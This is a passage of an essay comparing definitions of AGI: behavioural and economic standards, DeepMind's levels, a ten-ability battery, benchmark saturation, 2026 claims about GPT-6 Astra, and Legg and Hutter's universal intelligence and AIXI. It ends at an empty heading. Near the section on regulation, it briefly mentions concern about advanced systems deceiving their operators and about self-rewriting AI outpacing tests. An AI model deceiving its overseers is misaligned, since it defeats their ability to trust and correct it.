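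### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

In February 2026 four academics defended a behavioural standard for intelligence in the journal *Nature* and argued that current AI meets it. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". People infer understanding from conversation and problem solving, and the four academics think machines should be judged the same way.

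In Johnson's summary of the argument, general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike design or superhuman ability, since no person has all of these. The evidence is divided into three tiers, the first of which is the Turing-test level, covering basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. The four authors concluded that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that this was already more than we require of other people.

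The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous with the lookup table. He argues that inferring intelligence from behaviour means looking for the best explanation of that behaviour, given all the evidence. A glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation fruit. Similarly, a conversation may be good evidence that a person is intelligent but poor evidence that a machine built to produce humanlike text is. Maudlin dismisses the objection that the table would be too big, because the example makes a conceptual point. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can be smaller than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which the commentary disputes.

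In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus object that very different processes can lead to similar behaviour. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they have never seen, but this does not imply that they can reason flexibly about anything else. (Ng also cites pigeons, which can be trained to spot breast cancer on slides, but counts them as intelligent for that concept.) In a study of how people and language models judge news sources, the two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. This is a good reason to distrust a test that records only the verdict. However, the difference in confidence is also a difference in behaviour, so a better behavioural test would have detected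 it.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the comparison between people and machines is unfair. We have no complete explanation of human thinking, whereas engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci holds that this known mechanism explains their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. But if scientists ever fully explained how the brain works, the same reasoning would count against human intelligence. The argument also treats a description of the model's task as an explanation of how the model does it. *Representation in large language models* points out that the task does not determine which algorithm the model uses.

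Researchers have started to study how models produce their behaviour. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, writing on Daily Nous, mentions experiments that change a model's internal activity and support the view that it is carrying out something like an algorithm. A respondent in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cites studies of how models continue patterns that are new to them, and thinks it would be very strained to explain this ability as filling gaps between remembered examples. Such evidence is relevant to Block's argument because it concerns internal processing, but it does not establish that the processing is rich enough to count as intelligent.

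Other critics hold that no behaviour could prove a system is intelligent, because real intelligence requires understanding or conscious experience. John Searle, for example, claimed that someone could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding any Chinese.

Another objection, raised by Daniel Story on Daily Nous, is that the commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, yet calls it an anthropocentric bias to require tasks that involve a body. An alien that communicates only by radio might well be intelligent, but it could not do all the cognitive tasks that humans do, such as controlling their movements. The four authors could reply that they only said "almost all", but then much depends on which tasks they leave out.

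The commentary's answer about learning is its least convincing. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. The commentary replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is just as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of their skill at chess, but a learning-based definition gives less credit for skill that took more experience to acquire. The commentary offers people who prefer such a definition no reason to change their minds.

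## What do performance-based definitions of AGI measure?

Performance-based definitions of AGI all compare machines with people, but in different ways. OpenAI's definition compares them on paid work. Researchers at Google DeepMind rank a system against skilled adults, and a third group uses the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. A system can meet one of these standards and fall well short of another.

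### Economically valuable work

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, an AGI has to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter also commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This commitment would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so whether it applies depends on what counts as AGI. OpenAI has since given AGI less prominence. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's newer principles focus more on the present.

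The word "most" could refer to the share of workers or the share of wages. An AI that outperforms people in occupations that pay 60% of all wages but employ only 35% of workers would be an AGI by the wage measure but not by the worker measure. The work that counts as valuable also changes over time. Once software does a task for almost nothing, hardly anyone earns a living from it, and the task drops out of the total. An AI could therefore take over a lot of work without getting much closer to the threshold.

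*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) supports the charter's focus on what a system achieves rather than how. But it points out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. A system also produces economic value only when somebody uses it, and the law might keep a capable system out of hospitals. The paper proposes judging a system by what it could do if it were deployed.

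Profit is an even worse measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper objects that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems by performance and separately classify them as narrow or general. The table uses their examples. They thought no general system had got beyond the first level.

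| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | crowdsourced human workers |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
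| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaZero | none (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. This makes "Competent AGI" harder to reach than it sounds. The accountant may be better than average among accountants, but not also among translators, programmers and lawyers.

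A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them Emerging AGI.

The levels help explain why people disagree about whether AGI exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues say that this standard corresponds to Emerging AGI, while OpenAI's is closer to Virtuoso AGI. They think Competent AGI probably best matches many existing definitions, and Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean that level.

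Morris and colleagues include learning in their list of tasks. They say a general system must be able to learn new skills, since developers can't prepare it for every use in advance. They also want it to know when to ask for help. But they leave open whether a system has to pass these particular tasks, and what share of all the tasks it has to pass, though they expect that share to be very high but below 100%. A system could fail at learning and still be a Competent AGI if learning is only one task among hundreds. If learning is compulsory, the definition is partly learning-based, although it still doesn't limit how much experience the system may use.

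The scheme also has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead divides generality into levels, including one for agents that can operate in most human cognitive domains. That seems better, because a system that handles a third of human tasks is neither narrow nor fully general.

### A battery of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI with a well-educated adult, who sets the standard for both the range of its abilities and the level of each. They take their list of abilities from the psychological model that places fluid and crystallized ability under *g*. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

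| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The battery is a set of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed list of questions. Examiners can use the best tests available at the time and grade the answers by hand. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact questions, but two careful examiners could reach different total scores.

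The battery tests learning mostly under long-term memory storage. Typical tests are whether the system can answer "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?" and whether it still follows a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Both models scored zero. Long-term memory retrieval is a separate ability to recall existing knowledge fluently and accurately. GPT-5 scored 4 points for retrieval, all for fluency and none for avoiding made-up facts.

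Adaptation is worth another point. The examiner tests it with a card-sorting task, in which the person or machine has to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 did not get this point either. Storage and adaptation together are worth 11 points out of 100, so a system that could do neither might still score 89. Even full marks on storage would show that a system can retain what it has met, but would be little evidence of how many examples it needs to learn a difficult skill.

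Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around models' lack of long-term memory. The developers give a model a very large working memory, so that a programmer can paste in all the code for a project at the start of each session. This takes a lot of computation, and it fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. A user who sees only the results may think that the model remembers the project from one session to the next.

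### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems take ten tests, each marked out of 100. The first scores 60 on every test. The second scores 90 on six and 15 on the other four. Both average 60, but anyone who needs an ability measured by one of those four tests should choose the first system.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that penalises unevenness to different degrees. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is

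*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the scores' product, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. The even system gets 60 at all three values of *p*, while the uneven one gets 60 at 1, 44 at 0 and 30 at −1.

Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (The 58% comes from an earlier version of the battery's results.) The exact figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero whatever its other scores, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. Fourati's measure is a good way to show that a profile is uneven, but 24% is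 not a truer score than 58%.

The choice of weights also matters. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that scores 90% for speed gains 9 points, nearly as many as it loses for having no long-term memory. Reynolds doubts that such a system should count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights could be reasonable, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total, which seems the best solution. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to single scores would then apply only to the total.

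### Why the tests go out of date

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many academic disciplines, made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in the January 2025 paper that introduced the test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 57.2% with tools, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, also with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

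A test stops being useful once the best systems are close to full marks. If two models score 97% and 98%, the difference may come from a few badly worded questions, and the test can't show whether one model is much better than the other. Some developers also train on material that resembles the test. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to see whether the score drops.

Examiners then need harder tests. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced several tests that had become too easy for the top models. In one of the new tests, two models are asked for the same piece of work, such as a document or spreadsheet, and a third model judges which did better. The results feed into a rating like a chess player's, which has no maximum and so should stay useful longer than an exam. But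 the rating compares models only with each other, and the top model might still be worse at the job than an ordinary office worker.

The rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam is strong evidence that AI systems have become far better at answering expert questions. Tools and leaked questions may each account for part of the rise, but leaks can't explain most of the recent progress. In the month Astra came out, OpenAI presented a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One of its models had produced the proof, and no earlier proof had been published for a model to memorise.

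The rise is much weaker evidence about learning. The 8% and the 74.2% belong to different models, so no single system improved from one score to the other. Developers built better systems, perhaps by using more data, more computing power or better training methods, but exam scores do not show which of these caused the improvement. A model's score also does not depend on how much training it needed, or on whether it forgets each question right after answering it.

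### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". In an interview, he suggested that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Thompson, 2026). A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026).

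Both companies profit from excitement about AI, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. It was also Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents. These are reasons not to rely on the two men's word, but they do not show that either is wrong.

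The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal for AGI researchers, noted that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It compared Astra's results with many proposed standards, from Turing's imitation game to the levels of Morris and colleagues. It had no direct evidence for some standards, and for the imitation game it relied on results from earlier GPT models.

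Astra easily meets the least demanding definitions. If an AGI only has to handle an open-ended range of topics in language, then Astra qualifies, as did ChatGPT in 2023. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Agüera y Arcas still defends this view: "We got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that mastering language requires so much knowledge of the world that it makes every other ability possible. Evidence from earlier models suggests that Astra would probably pass an ordinary Turing test too.

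Whether Astra qualifies as Competent AGI is less clear. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of coping with unfamiliar environments, although the test's makers warn that a top score does not prove AGI. Astra is surely better than the median skilled adult at many cognitive tasks. Whether it is better at most of them depends on which tasks are counted, and Morris and colleagues deliberately did not list them.

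The evidence does not show that Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most paid work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, so it still fails often. These scores do not compare Astra with people, who might do worse on the same tasks. But a lot of paid work is physical, such as repairing boilers, and Astra cannot do it. If the charter covers only work at a computer, Astra comes much closer to meeting the definition. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, but that Astra does it faster. An employer may well count that speed as outperforming people.

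Astra's results also do not show that it meets the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires full marks on all ten abilities. The AGI Society quotes no benchmark score that measures whether Astra remembers what somebody taught it the day before. GPT-5 is an older and much weaker model, so its total of 57 should not be used as Astra's score.

Superintelligence requires more than any of these definitions, and the Navier–Stokes result is easy to misread as evidence of it. An internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society sensibly concludes that abilities spread over several systems do not amount to one system that has them all, even if a single company has all of those systems.

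Some critics would not accept any of these results as enough. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet first. In his view, it would learn and reason better than a person despite having read far less. This standard is based on learning, so an exam score cannot show that a system meets it.

### Is performance worth measuring?

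Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition of AGI must describe something possible, be internally consistent and allow people to measure progress. They think all three performance-based definitions fail. In their view, OpenAI's is impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing, and the levels require high performance on more tasks than any system with limited resources could manage. The battery calls human abilities "general", but they think human abilities are not general.

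The complaint about the battery is mostly about the term "AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition concerns human-level AI, and it would work just as well under that name. The complaint about the levels is too strong, because Competent AGI requires only median skill at most cognitive tasks. Those tasks include learning new skills, so the system need not have every skill in advance.

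The endless list of tasks makes testing difficult but not impossible, just as a driving examiner can judge a candidate without taking them down every road. Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. To show that a system falls short, a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. If a system keeps passing new tasks, its remaining failures will eventually be so unusual that they hardly matter. People would still have to agree on how to choose the tasks.

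A scale based on human performance also cannot rank systems that outperform everyone, a drawback that is harder to avoid. A chess program that beats every human is at Level 5, and so is its successor that beats the first program every time. Morris and colleagues want the highest level to include things that no human can do, such as communicating with animals, but percentiles of human performance cannot grade these. The levels could therefore show that a system had overtaken people, but not how far ahead it was or whether it was still improving.

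The best reason to measure performance is that users and regulators need to know about it. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays cares how often it misses a tumour, and hardly at all how many X-rays it was trained on. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job losses to become a concern at their Expert level, and deception by a system that outperforms its operators to become one at the Virtuoso level and above. They add that the order in which a system gains its skills may matter for safety, for example if it becomes strong in chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning.

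Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can create a pandemic virus and one that can attack power grids. A regulator should worry about either, whatever its total AGI score. This is a reason to measure particular abilities, and it means regulators have little reason to wait for a verdict on AGI.

Their list also includes "recursive AI", which could do all of AI research and development by itself and produce much better systems without human help. A performance test would then become outdated for a new reason, because the system could keep rewriting itself after the test. The hospital can rely on last year's error rate if its software has not changed since. For a system that keeps rewriting itself, a regulator would need to know how fast its abilities are changing as well as its latest score.

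## Is achieving goals in many environments a matter of performance or of learning?

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a scale that does not refer to people, to rank systems of any kind, including those that outperform all humans. They turned their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula that gives any system a number.

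In the formula, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess 1 every time. If they are heavily biased, a different guess may be better, and a good player will eventually notice the bias.

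The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, a rule for producing the next observation and reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
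- *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.

Each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. If simple environments count for more, agents that expect simple patterns will do better on average.

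Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the others, for a weighted total of 0.5. A generalist gets 0.5 in all three, for a total of 0.5 × 7/8 = 0.4375. The specialist scores higher, but only because its one environment is the simplest.

Chess is much more complex. If the shortest program for it took 1,000 bits, even a perfect player would gain no more than 2^(−1000) from chess. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. It usually repeats whatever has worked best, but chooses at random 10% of the time. It would play chess very badly, but it would pick up simple patterns in many environments where Deep Blue could do nothing.

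### Why the score rewards learning

The formula counts only rewards, so the definition is behavioural. Learning still raises an agent's score, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in each of ten rounds, and only one of the buttons gives a reward, of 0.1 per press. In one environment it is the left button, in another it is the right, and the two have equal weight. An agent that always presses left averages 0.5. One that starts with left and switches if it gets nothing scores 1 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, an average of 0.95. No agent can average more than this, because the first press has to be a guess.

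Legg and Hutter call most intelligence tests for people static, because these tests measure what someone knows or can solve on one occasion. In a dynamic test, the examiner gives feedback after each attempt and observes how the person adapts. Psychologists have rarely used dynamic tests, partly because they take so much of the examiner's time, but a computer could give them to a machine. Universal intelligence is a dynamic test of this kind.

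How fast the agent learns also matters. Legg and Hutter think that solving a problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it eventually may take little intelligence, since trying every possibility might be enough. Which of two agents scores higher can depend on the length of the test, as with the two programs that an examiner scored every day. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by limiting the total reward in every environment to 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards, so quick learners do better in some and patient ones in others.

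Chollet reads Legg and Hutter's informal definition as combining skill ("achieving goals") with adaptation ("in a wide range of environments"). The wording supports this reading, but their formula does not score adaptation separately. An agent that learns which button gives a reward and an agent whose designer guessed the right button get the same reward in that environment. The formula also does not deduct anything for prior knowledge, so a designer can raise an agent's score by building in knowledge that is useful in many simple environments.

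In reply to Block's lookup-table argument, Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Their definition, universal intelligence, therefore measures performance, but in conditions where learning is usually the best way to perform well.

### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, before he and Legg published the measure. It is called AIXI, and it works as follows:

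1. AIXI treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis about where it is. Each hypothesis starts with the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)), so simple ones are more probable.
2. After each observation and reward, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted them well and lowers the weight of the rest.
3. For each action it could take next, it considers all the ways things could go and works out the total future reward it should expect, averaged over the weighted hypotheses.
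4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward and returns to step 2.

AIXI gets the top score for performance by learning, though it has no separate instruction to explore. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it tries an unfamiliar action when what it expects to find out is worth more than the reward it gives up, and it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

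AIXI has the highest weighted average performance across environments, but other agents can beat it in particular ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because systems that start out with knowledge of our world would do better in it. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

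Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Researchers still use it as a theoretical model and have found other agents with similar guarantees. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes one that predicts how much reward each action will bring, without modelling its environment. The paper proves that in the long run the agent comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance, provided that it initially gives some weight to the truth.

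A program could also come as close as you like to AIXI's score without learning anything. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that it only has to store what AIXI would do for the first *k* steps and then repeat any fixed action. If *k* is large enough, the later rewards barely affect the score. The program stores AIXI's actions much as Block's machine stores Aunt Bertha's replies.

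### Can anyone measure it?

Since *K* is uncomputable, nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, and no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. If they defined randomness as passing particular checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

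Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical test. They generated random programs in a very simple programming language, discarded those that ran for too long, used each remaining program as an environment, and averaged the agent's rewards. They did not have to calculate *K*, because random generation produces short programs more often.

Most of the agents were tested on 10,000 samples. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order. An agent that acted at random scored zero. One that only tracked the average reward for each action did better, and several standard learning algorithms did better still. MC-AIXI, a simplified version of AIXI that an ordinary computer can run, scored highest.

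In shorter trials all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking. Legg and Veness think its complex model of the world takes a long time to learn but is the most powerful in the end. The practical test needs a cut-off on trial length, which the formula avoids, and this cut-off therefore determines how much the test favours fast learning over eventual performance.

### Which computer should measure the programs?

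The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it or, equivalently, on the programming language. Legg and Hutter call the chosen computer the reference machine. If, on another reference machine, the specialist's environment takes a 3-bit program and the third environment takes a 1-bit program, the specialist's environment has a weight of 1/8, and the specialist's total falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The generalist still has 0.4375 and is now ahead, although neither agent has changed.

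Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines changes *K* by at most the length of the translator. This difference may be negligible relative to the length of a very long program, but a translator of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admit that which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the reference machine, though they expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

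Leike and Hutter show how badly AIXI can do with a poorly chosen reference machine. Suppose the machine has a very short program for a world that is normal as long as the agent does nothing, but where the agent never gets any reward again once it acts. An AIXI that uses this machine assigns that world a high prior probability, so it does nothing unless it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. While it does nothing, that world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so it never learns that acting would not end its rewards.

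The same trick works for any routine that a computer can carry out. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a badly chosen machine can score as close as you like to the minimum when measured on another machine. There is also a machine on which "do nothing" gets almost the highest score possible. Hutter, who invented AIXI, thus helped to show that it is a "relative theory" of intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI will not end up acting optimally if its initial weights are badly chosen.

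These examples also show that an agent can learn without performing well. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly even when that policy is terrible, but it doesn't learn how much better the actions it never tries would be. In a game of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, a badly chosen machine can make AIXI get only a third of the answers right, while random guessing would get half.

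One reply is that such machines are contrived, and that people should use simple, natural ones. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how briefly each can imitate the others, but the calculation turned out to have no solution. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) partially answers the question by restricting how any class of suitable machines could assign its weights, but it does not pick out a single machine.

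Legg and Veness offer some experimental support for using a simple machine. The first one they tried ranked the agents sensibly, and small changes to it made little difference, though they acknowledge that this is only one data point. They also argue that a very powerful agent would do well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments before the test. With practice, an agent can learn which environments are common instead of relying on its initial assumptions.

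The deliberately bad machines are not a good reason to reject the idea, since any test gives silly results if someone rigs it. Close comparisons are a more practical problem. An agent that does better than another in nearly every environment will score higher on any reasonable machine. But if each does better in some environments, as in the three-environment example, which one counts as more intelligent may depend on which of two equally simple machines is used. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised the same problem about the weights of cognitive tasks, and the formula does not solve it.

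### How AIXI compares with today's AI

*From AGI to ASI*, the June 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses universal intelligence to describe what might come after human-level AI. Both Legg and Hutter are among its authors. It places three kinds of system on one scale:

- AGI is the Competent level of Morris and colleagues, with median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of them already.
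- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks.
- Universal AI is AIXI, the top of the scale. More and more powerful ASIs could approximate it but never reach it.

Genewein and colleagues do not calculate anyone's score, and they set no exact thresholds because the scale is continuous. A system that matched but did not exceed human experts at a broad range of tasks would fall between their AGI and their ASI. They also considered calling a system superintelligent only if it does equally well with or without help from a large group of people. They decided against this, partly because it could make the standard much stricter.

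Genewein and colleagues define AGI and ASI by performance, but AIXI is a learning algorithm, so they compare it with a model's architecture and training algorithm. The fair comparison for a trained model is an AIXI that has seen the same training data. The car example is therefore unfair to AIXI, because it compares a system prepared for driving with one that has no experience of roads.

Even in a fair comparison, a more specialized algorithm may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a large transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with its usual training method. But as the tests broaden towards the full range of computable tasks, AIXI is certain to overtake it eventually. Suppose a specialist scores 1 on one test and 0 on all others, while a generalist scores 0.4 on every test. The specialist has the higher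 average over two tests, 0.5 to 0.4, but the lower average over three, 0.33 to 0.4.

This guarantee has limited practical use. It does not establish how broad the tests must be before AIXI wins, and it does not apply to generalists that people can build. It also does not establish which tests a self-improving system would try to do well on. If its makers reward it only for results on a narrow set of tests, a specialized algorithm may remain the better choice.

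Genewein and colleagues nevertheless see some connection between AIXI and current methods, because training a large model to predict text from across the internet can be seen as a rough, practical version of AIXI's method of prediction. Developers could then add planning, the other main part of AIXI. They take this as some reason to think that current methods could lead to ASI, but call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. Today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning.

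### Should resources count?

The formula puts no limit on computing power or time, so a system that needs a planet full of computers scores the same as an equally successful one that runs on a phone. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that if two agents are equally good at achieving their goals, the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent. It suggests defining intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used", where optimization power is the ability that Legg and Hutter measure. Wang goes further and includes limited resources in the definition of intelligence itself.

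Legg and Hutter think that mentioning resources in the definition of intelligence is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the definition does not need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

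The rat example is a good objection to dividing ability by resources. A thermostat achieves very little but uses almost no computing power, so it might get a higher ratio than a person. It seems better to report ability and resource use separately, as Legg and Hutter in effect recommend when they call efficiency an important goal for AI but not part of the definition of intelligence. Their measure does account for one resource, experience, because an agent that needs less of it to learn will usually collect more reward.

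### Worlds that nobody cares about

Most of the environments in the formula interest no one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The score could drop noticeably if the agent failed at a trivial game of alternating between two buttons, but hardly at all if it failed at medicine.

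*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter can reply that they need some unequal weighting, and that favouring simplicity at least does not depend on any one culture or species. Favouring simplicity also means that the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns averages over all problems with equal weight, does not apply to their measure. But the need for unequal weights does not show that these particular weights are right.

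Chollet argues that a measure of intelligence has to refer to a definite range of tasks, and he rejects attempts to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains but would not survive on Venus, and we don't expect a fitness test to cover that. He thinks the human range of tasks is the only one we can meaningfully assess at present.

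People might not do especially well on the universal scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning algorithms could rival a human, because much of the brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses. Legg and Veness describe an experiment in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in small artificial environments. They suspect that the environments had a simple random structure that suited the algorithm. Such a result is close to irrelevant to whether a machine could run a hospital.

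Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be about as likely in the test as in life. Such a machine would be much harder to build. Genewein and colleagues allow for a measure that covers only tasks of current or future human interest, or one that gives such tasks more weight. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so giving more weight to the tasks of human interest seems better. But somebody would then have to decide which tasks matter to people, a kind of judgement that Legg and Hutter designed their measure to avoid.

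## How is intelligence defined as the ability to learn?

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, quick learners score well only because they collect more reward. A learning-based definition also includes the resources a system needed to gain an ability, which could be examples, time, computing power or energy. Researchers disagree about which of these to count.

### Chollet's formula

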